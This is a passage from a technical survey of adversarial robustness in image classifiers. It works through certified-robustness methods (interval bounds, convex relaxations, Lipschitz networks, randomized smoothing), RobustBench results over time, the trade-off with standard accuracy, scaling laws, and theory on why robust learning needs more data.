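Adversarial training was available throughout this period, and the tests of 2018 already distinguished it from most other defences. Since 2020, AutoAttack has let researchers reject many false defences with little effort. Robust accuracy has still risen slowly, which suggests that failed defences were not the main obstacle. The best CIFAR-10 result on RobustBench has gone from 66.56% in March 2021 to only 73.71% now, and the leading entries in 2021 were still forms of adversarial training.

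False claims made the progress harder to see. The highest published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in early 2020 was 68.7%, so the 66.56% reached a year later would have looked like a decline. Under AutoAttack, however, the best network in Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison reached 59.53%, so robust accuracy had in fact risen by seven points over that year.

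## Proofs that no small perturbation succeeds

Researchers can avoid depending on attacks by proving that a model is robust. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a stated set changes the model's answer on a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which it has a certificate. An image without one may still be robust, so

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

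Unlike adversarial training, certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, as Silva and Najafirad (2020) explain in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compared two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
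|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 73.55% | about 0% | 41.99% |
| Certified | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% |

The second network's robust accuracy must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%. The first may well be more robust, but the verifier proved nothing about any of the first ten images within its 1,000-second limit. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses that robustness and certifiability are independent. A linear classifier is always certifiable, because a formula gives its worst-case margin, but it may withstand only tiny changes.

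### Interval bounds by hand

The simplest certificates come from tracking the range of every number in the network. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons. Each neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

s = h₁ − h₂

The answer is correct when the score s is positive. For the input (1, 1), the score is 2. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.6 on the perturbation, each coordinate can range from 0.4 to 1.6.

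| Quantity | Value at (1, 1) | Interval bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 0.8 to 3.2 | 0.8 to 3.2 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0 | −1.2 to 1.2 | −1.2 to 1.2 |
| h₁ | 2 | 0.8 to 3.2 | 0.8 to 3.2 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0 to 1.2 | 0 to 1.2 |
| s | 2 | −0.4 to 3.2 | 0.8 to 3.2 |

No allowed change makes s negative, but the interval for s includes negative numbers, so there is no certificate. The lower bound of −0.4 combines h₁ = 0.8, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with h₂ = 1.2, which requires x₁ = 1.6, and no input satisfies both.

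This error grows with depth. Without the ReLUs, a second layer of the same kind turns the sum and difference into 2x₁ and 2x₂, whose true ranges are 2.4 wide, but the intervals are 4.8 wide. Each layer doubles the width of the intervals, while the true ranges double only every second layer, so after ten layers the intervals are 32 times too wide.

### Duality returns

In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) found tighter bounds by reviving the dual bounds of robust linear programming. The scores a network can produce for inputs in the perturbation set form a non-convex shape. Wong and Kolter enclosed this shape in a larger convex one, so that a proof for the larger shape also holds for the network.

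To do this, they replaced each ReLU with linear inequalities. If a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, the output is at least 0, at least z, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l). In the example, l is −1.2 and u is 1.2 for the second neuron, so h₂ is at most 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.6. The first neuron's input is always positive and needs no relaxation. Therefore

s ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.6 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.6

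The right-hand side is smallest at (0.4, 0.4), where it equals 0.2. The score can't be negative, so this is a certificate.

For a real network, finding the lowest score difference in the convex shape is a linear program with a variable for every activation, and each image needs one program per wrong class. Solving them all would take too long. But any feasible solution of the dual problem is already a valid bound, even if it isn't the best one. Wong and Kolter showed that the dual has almost the same form as the backward pass that computes gradients, so one such pass gives a bound once the ranges l and u are known. In the example it computes

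2 − 0.6 × (0.5 + 1.5) − 0.6 = 0.2

The first two terms are the worst-case margin of a linear classifier with weights (0.5, 1.5), and the last is the penalty from the relaxation.

They then trained networks to lower the loss computed from this bound. Their MNIST network provably had an error below 5.8% under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.1. A concurrent method for two-layer networks could guarantee only an error below 35%.

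A system can also use the bound to flag suspicious inputs without knowing their correct labels. If an attacker has changed the network's answer by moving an image by at most ε, then the original image is within ε of the altered one and gets a different answer. The altered image therefore can't have a certificate for ε, so a system that flags every uncertified input will catch it, along with some harmless images.

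An exact answer requires splitting the problem into cases. In the example, the cases x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂ both give the true minimum of 0.8. With n undecided neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases, so modern verifiers first use linear bounds to settle as many neurons as possible and split only the rest.

### Training for a certificate

Interval bound propagation (IBP) trains a network on the worst score differences that its intervals allow, so the network learns weights that keep those intervals narrow. Networks trained with tighter relaxations consistently do worse than those trained with IBP. Melis and colleagues cite as one explanation that tighter bounds make the training objective less continuous and so harder to optimize.

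IBP greatly lowers standard accuracy. At an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, it reaches 67.49% standard and 55.99% certified accuracy. Newer methods mix the IBP loss with adversarial training. Melis and colleagues train a network on PGD examples to match the probabilities an adversarially trained "teacher" gives on the unmodified images, and add a small share of the IBP loss. This raised standard accuracy to 79.21% and certified accuracy to 65.08%. At 8/255, the same method raised certified accuracy only from 35.28% to 35.84%.

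### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

A network's Lipschitz constant, the most it can multiply the size of a change to its input, also yields certificates. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes, and bounds computed layer by layer are far too large to be useful for ordinary networks. Researchers therefore build networks entirely from layers that never increase the size of a change, such as orthogonal matrices, which preserve Euclidean length, and ReLUs, so that the whole network has a constant of at most 1.

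For a network whose scores have Lipschitz constant L under the ℓ2 norm, Brau and colleagues give the certificate

certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

The certified radius is the lead of the top score over the runner-up, divided by √2 times the network's Lipschitz constant. The √2 is needed because a change to the input can lower one score while raising the other. Once the constant is known, computing the radius takes only one ordinary pass through the network. With the 2013 bound of about 790,000 on AlexNet's constant, a lead of 10 would certify a radius of about 0.000009. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network's lead of 10.2 disappeared within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a lead of only 0.34.

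The network must also learn large leads, or its certified radii will be valid but close to zero. Special loss functions encourage this. Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, and most networks of this kind have stayed small. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduced the computation by updating each matrix only within the set of orthogonal matrices. It also replaced convolutions with fixed shifts between neighbouring positions, which preserve length, and trained networks with up to two billion parameters. Transformers are harder to adapt because ordinary attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

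### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained certificates without examining the network's layers at all. They take any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g, which adds random noise to the image many times and returns the class that f chooses most often:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P[f(x + η) = c]

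Here η is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ (sigma) in every pixel value. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class and p_B that of the runner-up. The theorem states that g gives the same answer for every change with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01,

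R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

The proof works by finding the worst possible f. Among all classifiers that choose the top class for 99% of the noisy copies, the one that loses the most votes when the image moves by δ is linear, with its boundary perpendicular to δ. In the example, that boundary is 1.16 from the image, so the top class still gets about 63% of the votes after a move of length 1 and half after a move of length 1.16. Every other such f does at least as well, so the theorem needs no assumptions about f.

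The certificate is consistent with the earlier finding that resistance to random noise doesn't make a network robust, because it applies to the smoothed classifier g. The network f may still have an adversarial example very close to the image. A few such points hardly affect the vote, because the noise is much larger than the changes the certificate covers. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28.

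#### The cost of sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the certifier runs f on many noisy copies of the image and calculates a lower confidence bound on p_A. The certificate is therefore statistical, and with the usual setting the chance of issuing a false one is at most 0.1% per image. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 samples per ImageNet image. Certifying all 50,000 validation images that way takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image.

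The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer, σ = 0.5 gives a certified radius of at most about 1.6. Ten times as many samples raise this limit only to about 1.9.

The classifier f must also recognize very noisy images. A diffusion model can remove the noise first, as in the purification defences. Here the theorem applies to the denoiser and the classifier together as f, so a better attack can't invalidate the certificate. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, also trained the classifier on noise chosen to make the denoised image especially hard to classify.

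#### Large ℓ∞ limits in high dimension

An ℓ∞ limit of ε allows changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to ε√d, where d is the number of pixel values. A smoothing certificate covers all of these changes only if its ℓ2 radius R is greater than ε√d.

| Images | Pixel values | ℓ∞ limit | ℓ2 radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 |

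The radius of 1.16 from the example guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations of up to about 5/255 on CIFAR-10, but less than 1/255 on ImageNet. No proof that uses only p_A and p_B can guarantee a larger radius, because Cohen and colleagues showed that, for any perturbation longer than R, some classifier with the same p_A and p_B would give a different answer. Adding more noise increases the radius but also obscures the image. Images with more pixels can tolerate more noise, which partly offsets their smaller ℓ∞ guarantee.

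The conversion can still be useful at smaller limits. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that earlier work used it to achieve state-of-the-art certified ℓ∞ results.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table gives leading results from 2025 and 2026. Rows with different norms or limits aren't directly comparable.

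| Images | Norm and limit | Certified accuracy | Standard accuracy | Source and method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 65.08% | 79.21% | Melis and colleagues, interval bounds in training |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 35.84% | 53.69% | Melis and colleagues, interval bounds in training |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 (0.14) | 81.7% | 92.7% | Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz network |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 1.0 | 46.6% | 75.2% | Hedayatnia and colleagues, smoothing |
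| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 (0.14) | 41.2% | 57.0% | Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz network |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | 74% | 79% | Hedayatnia and colleagues, smoothing |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% | Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz network |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 64% | 79% | Hedayatnia and colleagues, smoothing |

Smoothing is far ahead on ImageNet. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. But Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so their figures have a margin of error of about nine points. Their method also needs 10,000 noisy copies of each image to produce a certificate. A Lipschitz network needs only one pass, and its proof has no chance of error.

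The highest certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 dates from 2023. SortNet, a network whose layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, originally reached 40.39%. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) increased this to 41.78% by adding generated images to the training data. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still calls Lipschitz methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" in this setting.

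RobustBench's main ranking uses the same norm and limit, and its best model has 73.71% accuracy under attack, 32 points above the certified record. The gap exists mainly because networks trained for certificates are less robust than the best adversarially trained ones appear to be. Melis and colleagues' network is almost as accurate under attack as it is certified to be, so even a perfect verifier would raise its certified accuracy by less than a point. Current methods can prove very little about the best adversarially trained networks.

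### What a certificate covers

A common objection is that a certificate covers only the stated perturbation set. A proof for ℓ2 changes up to 0.5 doesn't rule out a wrong answer when the whole image shifts one pixel to the left. A certificate also proves only that the answer stays the same, so a confidently wrong answer can have a large certified radius. Certified accuracy accounts for wrong answers on test images, whose labels are known, but a user with a new image can't check whether the certified answer is correct.

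The objection is a good reason not to call a certified model safe in general. It gives little support for testing by attack instead, because accuracy under attack also refers to one perturbation set and proves less about it. But certified training often lowers standard accuracy a lot, by as much as 20 points in the first comparison above, which is hard to justify if the real threat is a different kind of change. The methods can also work with other perturbation sets. For example, Brau and colleagues describe a text classifier with certificates for a number of edits to the input.

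A certificate also depends on the program that computes it. To estimate how far a matrix can stretch a vector, many Lipschitz certifiers use a method that approaches the true value from below. If the method stops early, L is too small and the certified radius is too large. Brau and colleagues describe a published certifier whose flaws led it to certify a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a limit of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that limit. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), which revealed the flaws, presents a certifier with a computer-checked proof of correctness. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.3, its certified accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points below the best result from an unverified program.

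## How far robust accuracy has risen, and what it costs

At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, the best certificates still cover fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 test images, so researchers measure progress by accuracy under attack. Because RobustBench tests old and new models with AutoAttack, its scores are comparable across years.

### The record on CIFAR-10

The table shows the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench each year. The last column gives the best standard accuracy any model had reached by then, mostly from a list Bunzel compiled. That list has only 93.57% for 2018, but Bunzel also cites an ordinary network from 2016 that reached 96.0%.

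| Year | What was new | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy of the same model | Best standard accuracy of any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD training | 44.04% | 87.14% | 96.0% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 59.53% | 89.69% | 99.37% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | 65.87% | 91.10% | 99.50% |
| 2021 | Training images with patches pasted in from other images | 66.56% | 92.23% | 99.50% |
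| 2022 | No improvement (best new model: 65.79%) | 66.56% | 92.23% | 99.50% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated images and a redesigned network | 71.07% | 93.27% | 99.50% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images and a larger network | 73.71% | 93.68% | 99.50% |

Robust accuracy rose by 29.7 points in six years. Almost three quarters of the rise, 21.8 points, came by October 2020, and the remaining 7.8 points took until 2024.

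### What produced the gains

The photographs added in 2019 had no labels, so an ordinary classifier assigned them, and adversarial training then treated those labels as correct. Later work replaced the photographs with images from diffusion models, which are trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and can then generate any number of new ones. RobustBench does not count the generated images as extra data.

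Several groups trained the same two network designs on different sets of images, which helps separate the effects of the images and the network. The smaller design has 28 layers and ten times the usual width. The larger has 70 layers, 16 times the usual width and 267 million parameters.

| Images added to the 50,000 originals | Smaller network, robust accuracy | Larger network, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
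| None | not listed | 57.14% |
| Photographs (2020) | 62.76% | 65.87% |
| 1 million generated (2021) | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated (2021) | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| 20 million (smaller network) or 50 million (larger), from a newer diffusion model (2023) | 67.31% | 70.69% |

The differences between rows are only approximate, because other details of the training also changed. Adding photographs raised the larger network's robust accuracy by almost nine points. The 50 million images from the newer diffusion model helped more than 100 million from the older one, so the quality of generated images matters as well as their number. With 100 million generated images, even an 18-layer network reached 58.50%, more than the 70-layer network reached without any added images.

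The best RobustBench entry trained only on the 50,000 original images dates from 2024 and has a robust accuracy of 58.09%, up from 57.14% for the best such entry in October 2020. New losses, schedules and attack strategies therefore added about one point in four years without extra images. Roughly half of the total rise since 2018 came from better training and larger networks, most of it by 2020. The other half came from adding images and using networks large enough to learn from them.

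A more controlled experiment supports this. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained one vision transformer several times, varying only the share of generated images in its training data. The table gives each version's accuracy on unmodified test images and under a 40-step PGD attack.

| Share of generated images | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
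|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Generated images raised both kinds of accuracy by about 17 points. The network trained on generated images alone did nearly as well as the one trained on the best mixture of original and generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues got a similar result with a convolutional network, which reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack after training only on generated images.

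### Claims above 73.71%

The highest AutoAttack score on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is 75.28%, from a method called MeanSparse. After adversarial training, it replaces activations close to their average with the average. The idea is that these small variations do little for ordinary classification, but an attacker can exploit them. However, the replacement creates flat stretches that mask the gradient, and an adaptive attack that got around them with BPDA removed the method's whole gain. The scores below are from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rankings of RobustBench.

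| Original network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2024 record | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 2023 record | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, 2023 record | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the network ended up with a lower score than it had before the addition, so Bartoldson and colleagues' unmodified network is back in first place.

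The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues has a better claim to the record, though RobustBench does not list it. Their largest model reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% standard accuracy. They used a standard training method, TRADES with ten attack steps, so nothing in the design obviously hides the gradient. They report a gain of 3.9 points over the previous best, measured against the 71.07% of 2023. The gain over Bartoldson and colleagues' network is 1.3 points.

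Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reported a still higher figure of 76.4% after replacing the last layer of Bartoldson and colleagues' network with one that compares an image's activations to a typical example of each class. The test used a purpose-built attack, under which the original network scored 74.1%, so the result is not directly comparable with AutoAttack figures. Wang acknowledges that the new layer obscures the gradient. The typical examples also depend partly on the other images in the batch, so the prediction for an image can change with the rest of the batch, whereas robust accuracy is usually defined for networks whose prediction depends only on the image itself. After what happened to MeanSparse, the 2.3-point gain needs to be tested with an independent adaptive attack before anyone can rely on it.

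### The loss of standard accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report standard accuracy but seldom compare it with an ordinary model's. In VanillaBench, Bunzel added this comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings.

One comparison measures robust models against the best ordinary model on a public list. This can exaggerate how much standard accuracy is lost through adversarial training, since the best ordinary models often have newer designs, and some were first trained on hundreds of millions of other images. Bunzel therefore also looked for an ordinary model with the same architecture as each robust one. Of the robust models, 90 had an exact match, 94 were compared with a related architecture, and two had no match. The table gives the average loss of standard accuracy in percentage points.

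| Images and limit | Robust models | Mean standard accuracy | Loss against the best ordinary model | Loss against the same or a related architecture | Loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

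The exact matches give the best estimate of how much adversarial training itself lowers standard accuracy, although there are only nine of them for the ℓ2 limit and ten for CIFAR-100. The 17.47-point drop for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. Bunzel lists the stand-in for the 70-layer network with a standard accuracy of 95.34% on CIFAR-100, exactly the figure given for the same stand-in on CIFAR-10. The closest ordinary network with a published CIFAR-100 result reaches only 80.75%, so the 95.34% looks like a CIFAR-10 score entered for CIFAR-100 by mistake.

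These averages include many old models. The mean standard accuracy of new robust models rose from 87.14% in 2018 to 91.42% in 2024 on CIFAR-10, and from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024 on ImageNet. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% standard accuracy. Wu and colleagues' transformer reaches 95.76%, within a quarter of a point of an ordinary wide network from 2016.

The remaining difference in accuracy on unmodified images still means many more errors. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 50 of the 10,000 unmodified test images, while Bartoldson and colleagues' network misclassifies 632 and Wu and colleagues' misclassifies 424. A user who never faces an attack therefore gets roughly eight to thirteen times as many errors with these robust networks as with the best ordinary model.

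With plenty of training images, putting more weight on robustness does surprisingly little to trade standard accuracy for robust accuracy, contrary to the usual view. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight that TRADES gives to robustness from 2 to 6, standard accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy did not rise (71.22% at the lower weight, 70.69% at the higher one). More images improved both accuracies. Adversarial training still lowers standard accuracy, though, and *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an obstacle to using it in practice.

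Some developers avoid part of the loss in standard accuracy by combining the outputs of a robust network with those of an ordinary one. Two such mixtures on RobustBench have about 95.2% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracies of 69.71% and 68.06%. However, the ordinary network can reintroduce some of its vulnerability to attack. *RobustBlack* (2024) compared leading ImageNet defences and found that one such mixture withstood AutoAttack best but did worse than the other top models against black-box attacks, which often use ordinary networks to compute their perturbations.

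### Is thirty points a lot?

In 2018, the best model failed under attack on 56% of the CIFAR-10 test images. The share is now 26%, or 25% for Wu and colleagues' transformer. The leading model's gap between standard and robust accuracy has fallen from 43 points to 20. By these measures the progress is substantial, since researchers have removed about half of the errors.

The progress can be called incremental because the training methods have changed little. The leading models of 2024 and 2025 still minimize the TRADES loss from 2019, using ten steps of the PGD attack from 2017, but they use more data and computation. Training Bartoldson and colleagues' best model to sort thumbnail images into ten classes took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By a rough estimate, training the original Llama language model with 6.7 billion parameters took 4 × 10²², only about forty times as many.

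Progress has also been slower with more classes. On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy was 36.88% in October 2020 and 42.66% in 2023, and Wu and colleagues raised it to 44.07%. The model still fails on more than half of the images under attack, while the best standard accuracy is 96.08%.

Robust accuracy has risen substantially over the whole period, but incrementally since 2020. Whether this slow rise continues depends on how much further additional data and computation can raise it.

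### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to answer this by fitting a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it. They trained wide residual networks of eight sizes on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They also varied image quality by running the diffusion models for fewer or more steps.

They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when the two match perfectly. Their worst images had an FID of 35.54 and their best 1.65. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training images, one of their formulas can be written as

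loss = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

where

B′ = B · (1 + FID)^t and E′ = E · (1 + FID)^s

A, B, E, α, β, s and t are constants fitted to the results. The loss combines performance on unmodified and attacked test images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the training set grows. The last term, E′, is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images of the given quality. Better images lower E′, from 0.56 at an FID of 1.76 to 0.48 at an FID of zero.

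The formula also indicates how to divide a fixed amount of computation. Training takes about 7,822 · N · D operations, and minimizing the loss under that constraint gives

best N ∝ (operations)^0.48 and best D ∝ (operations)^0.52

The best use of ten times the computation is therefore a network about 3.0 times as large, trained on about 3.3 times as many images. By this rule, a leading network of 2023 was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million on more images, and reached a robust accuracy of 71.59% instead of 70.69%. Their record model, which reached 73.71%, followed the same rule with more computation. It processed about 500 million images during training, with one original image for every seven generated ones.

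After converting loss into accuracy, they predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. They estimate that people's accuracy on the same attacked images is close to that. Reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ operations by their estimate, hundreds of millions of times what their best model used. That much computation would take 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024 about 3,000 years.

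The law predicted the results for two sets of generated images that were not used in the fit, so it is reliable within the range tested. But the plateau is extrapolated over nearly nine orders of magnitude, which makes small errors in the fitted exponents grow large. A second formula that fitted the data about equally well gives a floor of 0.52 for perfect images instead of 0.48.

The constants also come from one family of networks and one training method. Wu and colleagues' transformer trained for 10,000 epochs, also 500 million images at the usual 50,000 per epoch, and was 1.3 points more robust. A new architecture can therefore shift the curve, though this one shifted it only slightly, and part of the gain may come from extra computation. The estimate of 10³⁰ operations is best read as the computation needed to reach human level by scaling up current methods, and a different method might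 need less.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet, where the usual perturbation limit is 4/255, architecture clearly affects robust accuracy. *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit with a collection of trained models, includes an adversarially trained VGG13, an early convolutional network, with a robust accuracy of 23.08%. In the same collection, a small vision transformer has 4.3 points more robust accuracy than ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size, and 1.3 points more standard accuracy.

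The highest AutoAttack score among the ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison is 62.12%, with 78.80% standard accuracy. That model also uses MeanSparse, so the true figure may be lower. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported 71.0% with a one-billion-parameter network, adversarially trained on a dataset of one billion images. The same approach improved robustness to ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes by about 14 and 13 points over the previous best, although training had used only ℓ∞ changes. Training on very large numbers of real photographs thus seems to raise robust accuracy on ImageNet, as training on generated images did on CIFAR-10.

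White-box tests, which give the attacker the model's parameters, understate how well these models resist an attacker who lacks them. In *RobustBlack*, AutoAttack succeeded against four leading ImageNet models in 26% to 28% of cases, while two methods that compute the perturbation on a substitute network succeeded in only about 1%. That rate depends on the substitute, and one that had itself been adversarially trained might work better. But if a company keeps its parameters secret, the robustness already achieved stops most of the simplest attacks.

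### Large models without adversarial training

Most of today's large image models were trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images without adversarial training. If large, varied datasets were enough to produce robustness, these models should be robust.

The broadest recent test covers 36 such models, including CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) altered ImageNet pictures by adding noise, coloured geometric patterns or unrelated objects, and also used blurred pictures and artistic renditions of the same classes. They measured how often a model no longer recognized a picture it had recognized before. This failure rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for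 every tenfold increase in parameters.

The training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, so going from the smallest to the largest corresponds to a difference of about 13 points. That overstates the effect of data, because the models trained on more images also tended to be larger. Careful selection of images seems to matter more than their number. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, and SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as much data came close but did not match it.

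The changes were easy to see, had no size limit and followed fixed procedures, so these results don't measure robust accuracy and are closer to results on common corruptions.

Bartoldson and colleagues gave a vision-language model, GPT-4, the 2,629 slightly altered test images that their best network had misclassified under attack, and it named the original class for 44.12% of them. They calculate that GPT-4 would score 85.31% on all 10,000 images if it classified the rest correctly. This is well above their own network's 73.71%, but the comparison is unfair because AutoAttack had computed the changes to fool their network. A fair test would need changes computed to fool GPT-4.

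## Arguments for why robustness is harder to learn

Three common explanations for the slow rise in robust accuracy are that robust learning needs many more examples than ordinary learning, that it conflicts with standard accuracy, and that it needs much larger networks. Another explanation is the amount of computation needed to find a robust classifier. All these arguments start from mathematical models far simpler than photographs, so how well they apply in practice depends largely on whether real images share the relevant properties.

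### One example or many

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a classification problem for which a single labelled example can be enough. The two classes, labelled +1 and −1, are centred at θ and −θ, where θ is a hidden vector of d numbers with Euclidean length √d. Each example is the centre of its class plus independent normal noise in every entry, with standard deviation σ at most a small multiple of d^(1/4). The learner takes one example x with label y and uses yx as the weights of a linear classifier. This classifier is wrong on at most 1% of new examples.

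Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. The noise in each entry is five times as large as the signal, but the score w·x sums contributions from all 10,000 entries. For a new example of the +1 class, the score averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so it is almost never negative.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of ε lowers this score by ε‖w‖₁. The weights are mostly noise and have an average magnitude of about 4, so an attack with ε = 0.25 lowers the score by about 10,200. The average score falls slightly below zero, and robust accuracy is a little under 50%. Averaging four examples reduces the noise in the weights, so the same attack lowers the score by only about 5,400, and the robust error is below 0.1%.

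With n examples, the noise in each weight is σ/√n. The number of examples must grow in proportion to ε²σ² to keep the attack weaker than the signal, and so in proportion to ε²√d when σ is a fixed multiple of d^(1/4). If d rises to a million and σ to 15.8, ten examples give about as little robustness as one example did before.

No other learning method can do much better. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every method has an expected robust accuracy of about 50%, no better than guessing. With so few examples, the learner's best estimate of each entry of θ is usually smaller than ε (about 0.2 in the example with σ = 5), so an attacker can cancel the estimated signal.

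This result depends on how the data in each class are distributed. In a second model, every pixel value is −1 or +1 and matches the pattern of its class slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for standard accuracy, and linear classifiers need many more for robust accuracy. But a classifier that first rounds each value to −1 or +1 undoes every change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example for both kinds of accuracy.

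MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, which helps explain why robust accuracy on them reached about 90% so early. Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a step that rounds each pixel to black or white was nearly enough for a network to match the best known robustness on MNIST at ε = 0.1. The same step would destroy much of a colour photograph because colour photographs contain many intermediate values.

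### Whether 50,000 images are enough

The lower bound applies to every procedure that starts from n examples, including one that first trains an image generator on them. The diffusion models used for the recent CIFAR-10 records were trained on only the 50,000 original training images, yet their generated images helped raise robust accuracy from about 58% to over 73%. The original images must therefore have contained enough information for the higher accuracy, and earlier training methods failed to extract it. Too little information in the training set may limit future progress, but it doesn't explain why robust accuracy stayed below 60% without generated images.

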